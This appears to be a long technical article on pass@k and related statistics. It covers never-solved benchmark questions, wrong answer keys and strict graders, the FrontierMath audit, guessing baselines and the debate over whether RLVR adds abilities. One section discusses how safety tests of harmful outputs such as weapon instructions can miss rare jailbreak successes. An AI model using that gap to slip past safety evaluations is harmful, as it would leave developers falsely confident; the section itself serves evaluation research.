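| 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
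| 10,000 | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 80.0% | 100.0% |

With 100 questions and 1,000 attempts at each, the twenty hard questions in the second benchmark would produce an average of 0.02 successes in total. About 98 times in 100, they would produce none, and nobody could tell the two benchmarks apart from the results.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using models to check software, proves the general result. If a share z of the questions moves from s = 0 to s = ε, the results of n attempts at a randomly chosen question differ with probability at most z × n × ε. For any fixed n, a small enough ε makes this probability negligible, yet the limit of the curve still rises by z. The data therefore can't establish a lower limit on z above zero. They do give an upper limit, because the questions with s = 0 can't outnumber those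 still unsolved, allowing for sampling error.

The same paper constructs two distributions of s with exactly the same pass@1 (10%) and pass@2 (18.1%). In the first, s varies smoothly and pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. In the second, s is either 0.19 or 0, and pass@k approaches 52.6%. At k = 10, pass@k is 52% for the first and 46% for the second, but at k = 100 it is 90% and 53%. Values at small k can therefore be very weak evidence about the limit, even when more attempts would make the difference obvious.

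Researchers who fit a curve with a ceiling will usually get a value for the ceiling. Levi multiplies the formula by a constant that represents the highest pass@k a language model can reach. Levi also fits the same data with a different statistical model, in which all questions are equally hard and successive attempts become less independent. Both describe the curves well, so we can't tell from the curve alone which mechanism produced it. Bay and Yearick's finding that fresh attempts are independent favours Levi's first model.

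*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real paid jobs, multiplies pass@k by a chosen ceiling, on the grounds that outside constraints can prevent success however often an agent tries. This ceiling is an assumption, and it also lowers the score at k = 1, so an agent that completed every job on the first attempt would still score below 100%.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends fitting several plausible curves, with and without a share of tasks that have zero chance of success, and reporting how much the estimated ceiling changes. A confidence interval around a single fitted ceiling is valid only if that type of curve is right. This also applies to Epoch AI's estimated ceiling for FrontierMath.

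The sampling and grading procedure is better evidence than the pass@k curve of whether unsolved questions are out of reach. Unless something in that procedure makes success impossible on some questions, such as a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens, a short length limit or a wrong answer key, a plateau in the curve must come from questions the model has a tiny but nonzero chance of solving on each attempt.

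### Predicting large-k results from small budgets

It may be impossible to learn the curve's limit from samples, but forecasting its value at k = 1,000 is a more modest aim. The usual method is to plot the curve on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line, and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve may also follow a different trend from the later part.

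As an invented example, suppose that s, the chance that a single sample is correct, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 on 90% of the questions and is 0.0001 on the other 10%. The unsolved share is then 55% at k = 1 and 18% at k = 10. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 2% at k = 1,000, but the true share is 9%. The early drop comes almost entirely from the easier 90% of questions, while nearly all the questions still unsolved at k = 1,000 are from the hard 10%.

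Kazdan and colleagues estimate the spread of s instead:

1. They give the next attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far and, among ties, the one with the fewest attempts. Hard questions therefore get most of the budget.
2. They assume that s follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β.
3. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes and attempts most likely. A question with no successes still contributes, because the calculation uses its number of attempts.
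4. They average 1 − (1 − s)^k over the fitted distribution.

To test this, they used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). In the main comparison, the methods used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem. The straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which fits a distribution to success rates sorted into bins, consistently underestimated success at large k. The new method was the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

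In a simulation with s spread evenly over 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the new method's typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.25 percentage points. The binned method's error was 17 points with equal attempts per problem, and 5 points when it also concentrated its attempts on the hard problems. The test was favourable to the new method, because an even spread is a beta distribution and so the method's main assumption was exactly true.

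In another simulation, half the problems had s = 0.3 and half had s = 0. When every problem got the same number of attempts and there were few attempts in total, the forecasts were too high because the method couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected the forecast at k = 1,000 much faster. But a beta distribution gives no probability to s being exactly 0, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows, although the true limit here is 50%. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that does give some probability to s = 0. They couldn't measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000 with their data, and they point out that AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than those tested in the paper.

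### Thirty-two attempts at terminal tasks

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) show in *Blind Spots* how much the choice of k can affect a comparison between models. They tested three models on terminal tasks, which are jobs done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. Each model made 32 independent attempts at every task in two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B and its further-trained version, Tmax-9B, have 9 billion parameters each. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and represents frontier models, although the best systems score considerably higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

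| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 15 of 100 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 16 of 100 |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 8 of 100 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 56.2% | 39 of 89 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 61.8% | 34 of 89 |

On TBLite, GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B shrinks from 17.7 points at k = 1 to 8 points at k = 32. The small models can solve most of the tasks they fail on a single attempt, but not reliably. The two small models also switch order as k grows, as models before and after training sometimes do, though here by a single task.

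Suvarna and colleagues describe the remaining tasks as outside a model's reach at the budget used. The budget matters because a task with no success in 32 attempts can still have an s of up to 8.9%, by the 95% bound.

Qwen3.5-9B solved a task about registering a machine-learning model in 1 of 32 attempts. It never solved another, which involved a web connection with login tokens. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 29 attempts at the first task and 26 at the second. These counts are strong evidence that GLM-5.2 is better at both tasks, but only weak evidence that the second is harder than the first for Qwen. If Qwen's success rate s were 1/32 on both, it would have a 36% chance of failing all 32 attempts at either one.

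The software that connects a model to the terminal, or harness, also changes s. In a separate test on TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% with one harness and 25.0% with another. GLM-5.2's score ranged from 72.8% to 84.2% depending on the harness. That 11.4-point gap is wider than the 8 points between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B at k = 32. The number of never-solved tasks therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

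### No successes in a hundred trials

Safety tests usually check for something the model should not do, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. Suppose it does this once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts will find nothing 99% of the time. If users then make a million similar attempts, they will get about 100 successes.

If a model fails a question in all 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on s, its chance of success per attempt, is about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 successes in a million attempts. But s could also be much lower. If it is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The tester would need about 58 million attempts, all failures, to be confident that a million more would probably all fail.

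An average success rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has s = 0.0001, or that one prompt in 10,000 works every time. A million users who each tried one random prompt would get about 100 successes in either case. But in the second case, anyone who finds a working prompt can repeat the success and share the prompt.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such prompts from a small test. They mostly avoid sampling by computing, for each test prompt, the model's probability p of writing a particular harmful text. This takes one pass through the model and works even when p is far too small to observe by sampling. They convert each p into the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring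 prompts and extend it to estimate the highest p among many more prompts.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they give developers false confidence.

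This helps most when the risk rises gradually across prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 always works and the rest give no sign of it, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 probably won't reveal it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption a determined attacker could easily violate.

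### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a never-solved question only if they know how the evaluator tried to solve it. A pass@k report should therefore give:

- the number of attempts per question, and pass@k at several values of k;
- the prompt, any tools and the harness;
- the decoding rule, including temperature and inherited cut-offs;
- the token limit, and how many responses reached it;
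- the verifier, and any checks of its accuracy;
- the number of questions never solved, and the number solved exactly once.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage at large k. Measuring at only one value of k can hide this reversal, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* reports results for five values of k from 1 to 256.

A response that reaches the token limit is unfinished rather than wrong, so Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, count correct, wrong and unfinished responses separately. In one example, Qwen3-8B tried three times to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. The first attempt gave 97 after 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and the third was still testing small primes at the limit of 4,096. Their statistical model estimates how the share of each outcome changes with the limit, and they combine it with Kazdan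 and colleagues' method to predict pass@k at any limit up to the one used. They checked these predictions only up to k = 10.

A small token budget is more likely to make a longer task look unsolvable. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts at a smaller budget would all have failed, misleadingly suggesting that the attack was beyond the models' abilities.

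The number of questions solved exactly once limits how many new ones a modest amount of extra sampling should solve. If s is a question's chance of being solved on each attempt, the expected share of questions with exactly one success in n attempts is the average of n × s × (1 − s)^(n − 1) over the questions. The expected gain from one more attempt is the average of s × (1 − s)^n, and each later attempt adds no more than the one before. The expected gain from doubling the number of attempts is therefore at most the expected share solved exactly once. If 4 of 100 questions have exactly one success after 32 attempts, another 32 should solve at most about four new ones, allowing for sampling noise. The count puts no useful limit on what ten million attempts would solve.

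### Alternatives to pass@k

Meir and colleagues prefer to count how many different questions a model solves for a given total number of attempts, which they call coverage@cost. The result depends on how the evaluator divides the attempts, since staying with each question until the model solves it can use up every attempt on one hard question. Meir and colleagues prove that it is best to give every question one attempt in turn and drop each one as soon as the model solves it. On the invented benchmark at the start of this section, 1,000 such rounds would take about 55 attempts per question on average and solve the same share of questions as 1,000 attempts at each. However, because the evaluator stops at the first success, they learn little about how reliably the model solves the easier questions.

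Other statistics, such as pass^k, measure reliability. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, reports the counts needed to calculate both. The figures below are for one of its settings, with eight attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks never solved | Solved 1 to 7 times | Solved all 8 times | pass@8 | pass^8 |
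|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 24% |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 4% |

Opus solved the most tasks on all eight attempts, but it also left the most tasks unsolved. For a bank that needs dependable software, the last column is the relevant one. The never-solved counts are better for judging which tasks a model can solve at all, although eight failures on a task are weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

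Cover@τ, the share of questions with s of at least τ, lies between these two. *Beyond Pass@k* describes low thresholds as measuring the breadth of a model's abilities and high ones as measuring their depth. Evaluators have to estimate this measure from finite samples too. With 32 attempts and a threshold of 10%, a question needs at least four successes to count, and a question with s = 0.15 will get fewer than four about 27% of the time.

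A minimum success rate also excludes rare abilities from the score by design. That is reasonable for a customer who will run a model once per task, but in a safety test, a 1% threshold would give the same score to a model that never produces the harmful result and one that produces it 100 times in a million attempts.

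## Wrong answer keys, strict graders and lucky guesses

All these measures, from pass@k to Cover@τ, depend on the verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. A wrong answer key can make a question look unreachable even if the model solves it every time. A grader that checks only the final answer can give a model credit for a lucky guess.

Let c be the chance that a response is truly correct, r the chance that the verifier rejects a correct response, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The success probability is then

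s = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a

Some invented cases show how these errors affect repeated sampling:

| Case | c | r | a | s | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Verifier rejects half of the correct responses at random | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Wrong answer key | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Model can't solve the question, but one wrong response in 1,000 passes | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 63% |

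Random rejections of correct responses hardly matter over many attempts, because some correct response will be accepted. If the answer key is wrong, every correct response is rejected, so more attempts don't help unless the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Wrongly accepted responses matter more as the number of attempts, k, grows, since a single one is enough to count the question as solved.

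### A ceiling for FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve if they had unlimited attempts. It used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. The model can run Python code and must submit a function that returns the answer, typically a large integer or a complicated exact expression. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), 32 runs of GPT-5 gave these results:

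| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gain shrank by about one point each time the number of runs doubled. If that continued, 64 runs would add another half point and further runs would add nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's ceiling below 50%. It acknowledged that it couldn't tell from the runs whether a success probability was zero or just small, which is why a plateau can't prove that a ceiling exists.

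As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, bringing the total to 132 per problem. Every attempt failed. If a quarter of the never-solved problems had been solvable within 100 more attempts, a random ten would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. The check therefore rules out a large share of such problems, though a smaller share could still be solvable.

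Epoch AI also pooled these runs with 95 others by various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%). GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved, while 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent was the only model with a web search tool, and Epoch AI thinks this explains the difference, because some of the problems require adapting obscure results. That is plausible, but running the same agent without search would have been a better test.

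Epoch AI estimated a ceiling for all the models together. It extended the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which added 7 points to the 57%, and allowed another 6 points for the remaining models. The total was 70%, which it described as guesswork. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for errors in 10%, which left about 20% of FrontierMath as probably out of reach for the models of the time.

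### The audit

The allowance for errors was far too small. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's web page. The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these totals, which include a few public problems:

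| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 |

The audit began after OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, found more errors than expected during its own tests, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians then reviewed them one by one.

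Errors can persist even in public problems. In a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote FrontierMath's first public example problem conceded that its statement had contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had reported before.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published how many of the never-solved problems had errors. In October 2025, 125 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 were unsolved, and the audit later corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers. The two groups probably overlap, since an answer to a problem with a wrong key is very unlikely to be marked correct, but the similar totals don't show that they are mostly the same problems.

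The errors still undermine the estimated ceiling. Epoch AI expected about 30% of the 290 problems, or 87, to remain unsolved however often it ran the models. More than 87 problems had errors, so errors could in principle account for all the unsolved ones. Even if errors were no more common among never-solved problems than elsewhere, about four of the ten problems in the 132-attempt check would have been faulty, and GPT-5's failures on those would be weak evidence about its abilities.

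### Better models or better answer keys?

Scores on Tier 4, the research-level problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, but the problems changed partway through.

| Model | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
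| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

These are scores for single runs, and another run can give a different result. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two. GPT-6 Astra didn't reach 100% in its run, but it solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. As 量子位 explains, every remaining Tier 4 problem now has a correct solution from at least one model, and Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

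Better models must account for part of the rise. Before the audit, models had together solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems across all runs, according to Epoch AI. The audit corrected or removed 19 problems in the tier, so at least 9 of the 28 problems that no model had solved had no known error that could explain the earlier failures. Models have since solved those as well.

The corrections had a large effect too. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the corrections and 72.5% after them. It also reports that scores rose for all the models, while their ranking stayed much the same.

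On these figures, the corrections raised GPT-5.5's score by about 37 points, and replacing it with GPT-6 Astra added another 25 on the same corrected problems. GPT-5.5's original score of 35% on 48 problems is 17 correct answers. Removing seven problems it had failed would raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41%, and also solving all 12 corrected problems would take it to 71%. The reported 72.5% is slightly higher, so luck or changed settings probably helped as well, and the split is only approximate.

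The order of the two changes also matters. With the old answer keys, even a perfect model could hardly have scored much above 62%, because 38% of the problems had errors, so most of GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.5 would not have shown up in the scores.

None of these scores tests the 70% ceiling, which applied to the models of October 2025 on Tiers 1–3. Testing it would require rerunning those models on the corrected problems.

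*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects. The audit confirmed 668 items, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

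Both audits used models to help find errors, which may make the corrected scores slightly too high. A wrong key gets noticed when it disagrees with the models' answers, but not when it matches a common model mistake. Human experts made the final decisions in both, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Correct answers that a program misreads

A correct key is no help if the grading program misreads the response. Most such programs for mathematics search the text for a final answer in a box, a standard way of marking it. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, examined responses from a small DeepSeek model and found seven ways in which common grading programs can fail:

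| Failure | Answer key | Response | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 5 or 13 | Gives both | Reads only one |
| Correct answer comes late | 150 | 50, then 100, then 150 | Takes an intermediate value |
| Correct answer comes early | 42 | 42, later 84 | Lets the later answer override it |
| Correction | 25 | 20, corrected to 25 | Keeps the first answer |
| Order doesn't matter | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 4 | Requires the same order |
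| Missing label | 4 | A boxed 4 | Requires the word "Answer:" |
| Multiple choice | C)1000 | C | Requires the full text of the option |

A grading rule that fixes one failure can cause another. A program that reads only the first boxed answer misses later corrections, while one that reads only the last misses a correct answer that the model later replaced. In the case where the model boxes 42 and then 84, Mayilvahanan and colleagues would accept any correct boxed answer. But this allows several guesses per response, and a model that settles on 84 has arguably got the question wrong.

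How much s falls depends on how consistently the program makes the error. If the model writes "Answer:" in one response out of ten, the missing-label failure reduces s to a tenth of its proper value, and more attempts can make up for that. If the model always answers with the letter alone and the program accepts only "C)1000", s is zero.

### Problems chosen because models fail them

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted problems that small open models fail even in 1,024 attempts, without grading errors being the cause. They built MATH-Beyond in these steps:

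1. They collected 53,682 problems from two large sets of competition mathematics.
2. They kept only problems with whole-number answers, and removed multiple-choice questions, questions that referred to figures and questions containing Chinese characters. This left 34,515.
3. They gave a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters 16 attempts at each problem, kept those it never solved, and took a random sample of them.
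4. Two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, made two attempts at each problem. A problem stayed in the set only if at least one of them reproduced the answer in the key.
5. They removed exact copies of problems in standard benchmarks, leaving 184.
6. They ran 21 models with at most 8 billion parameters on these problems, with 1,024 attempts per model and problem.

The final collection has 181 problems that at least one of the 21 models never solved. All 11 models that the researchers classed as base models failed to solve a harder subset of 41, in a combined 11,264 attempts per problem. Most of these problems aren't especially hard for people. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5 rated none of the 41 above 6.5.

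The fourth step is a good safeguard against wrong keys, since a wrong key would survive only if a stronger model made the same mistake. It also excludes any problem beyond the reach of those stronger models. FrontierMath couldn't use this filter without losing the problems it was built to include.

They then gave further-trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem that the corresponding starting model had never solved:

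| Starting model | Trained model | Training method | Problems the starting model failed | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
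| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Learning from a stronger model's reasoning | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Learning from a stronger model's reasoning | 116 | 66.4% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate the smallest gains by counting every success as an expansion of what the starting model could do. DeepScaleR's 5.2% is six problems, and the starting model might have solved a few of them in another 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such a rerun to score nearly zero but don't report one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gains of the two Qwen3 models, which solved most of their problems.

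### Lucky guesses

An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses uniformly has s = 0.001 on every problem. With 1,024 guesses per problem, it would solve about 64% of them. If it never repeated a guess, it would solve every problem within 1,000 guesses. With a billion possible answers, 1,024 guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Epoch AI chose large answers for FrontierMath for this reason, and doesn't worry about blind luck there.

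Guessing can do better than this if some answers are more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested a program that ignores the question. Its k attempts are the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set. They compared it with the model responses that Brown and colleagues had stored for 128 MATH problems. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B.

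| Method | Problems solved with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 responses from Llama-3-70B | 97% |
| 10 responses from Llama-3-70B, then 990 common answers | 91% |
| 1,000 common answers | 73% |

To measure how much the model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues subtract the guessing score from the model's score and divide by the share of problems that guessing leaves unsolved. For Llama this gives (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 89%, so the model solved most of the problems that the list missed. Every Pythia model scored below the list. The smallest ones had seemed to have hidden abilities because Pythia-160M's score on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

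On factual questions about people and things, the list also beat repeated sampling by stronger models once k was large enough. Many of these questions had few likely answers.

Yona and colleagues then read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the best of the models that did worse than the list, had reached the correct answer. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. One problem asked how far a cyclist had ridden, and the model got the correct 5 miles by multiplying a ratio of times by 5 and then solving an unrelated equation. Ten responses from one weak model aren't enough to estimate how often current models do this, but they show that a correct answer may not be evidence of a correct method.

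A guessing baseline is a simple check for any benchmark with short answers. If s on a question is no higher than a sensible guesser's success rate, a success among thousands of attempts doesn't show that the model can solve the question.

### Checking the reasoning as well

Evaluators can avoid rewarding lucky answers by accepting a response only if its reasoning is correct too. The pass@k formula stays the same, but s becomes the chance that a response has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of its attempts, and only a tenth of those right answers come with correct reasoning. Then pass@100 is 63% if the verifier checks only the answer and 10% if it also checks the reasoning.

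This can make a large difference even where blind guessing is hopeless. When Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems, and they had relied on true assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, similarly said that AI systems had always looked for numerical shortcuts to his problem, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

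Another model can check the reasoning, but the more attempts it checks, the more likely it is to accept an unsound one. If 1% of responses reach the right answer by an unsound argument and the checker accepts one in twenty of those, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success in a thousand attempts is then 39%.

Human experts are better judges, but they can't read thousands of attempts. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty reviewers in October 2026 to grade five systems on ten problems. The reviewers marked anonymised solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. They gave wrong solutions negative marks, so a system that couldn't solve a problem did better by leaving it blank.

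GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a larger system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The one system built on an openly available model solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, a flaw that checking against an answer key could not have detected.

### Proofs that a computer checks

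A proof checker can examine every step of every attempt with little computing power. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses one to test models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose the questions he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026, and the benchmark turns them into 68 conjectures.

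Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the model must prove it or its negation. A separate program, running where the model can't interfere, checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions. The grading doesn't rely on an answer key that could be wrong, and a guess of "true" or "false" doesn't count without a proof.

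Translating a conjecture into Lean can still introduce mistakes, which could make the statement much easier or harder than the original. Fifty of the statements came from a public library run by Google DeepMind. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that the organisation is seeking more expert review.

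Lean can also be too strict a test of mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of budget before formalising it. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

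The alternative for open problems is to ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. This avoids formalising a proof, but each problem needs its own checking program. Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in that benchmark have no solution of the required form.

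Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra also correctly disproved a third conjecture, the oldest in the set, which Erdős posed in 1931. But a pricing error had let it spend $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom counted the problem as unsolved.

They then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting all attempts, it solved five conjectures:

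| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. It averaged about three attempts per conjecture, and three failures rule out only success probabilities above about 63%. Problems 548 and 571 could easily have been among the failures, since Astra solved each in only one of three attempts.

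According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had a solution from some source by 29 October 2026. Twelve of these solutions were new since the first tests, and at least five of those were to conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in two to five attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

OpenAI used a different procedure from the benchmark's. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The rest didn't have to meet the benchmark's requirement that a model formalise its argument within $300. The new solutions may therefore be partly due to the looser requirement as well as to a stronger model.

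## Whether training brings new answers within reach

When a newer model solves a problem that an older one kept failing, training may have given it a new ability, or it may have made the model more likely to give an answer that the older one would have given once in ten thousand attempts. Researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. In RLVR, the model attempts each training question several times, and an automatic verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make responses similar to the correct ones more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

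### Base models that catch up

The debate took its present form with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts per question in most tests, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

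The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run, testing it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

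| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable on questions it could already solve but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when its temperature was raised to make its output equally varied.

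Learning from a much stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every k.

### What the crossing curves leave open

Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's potential if any of its k attempts succeeds, and they use the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the most that training could achieve. This assumes that pass@k at the chosen k marks the limit of the model's ability. They concede that even random tokens would solve everything if k were astronomically large, but they reply that the base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to make.

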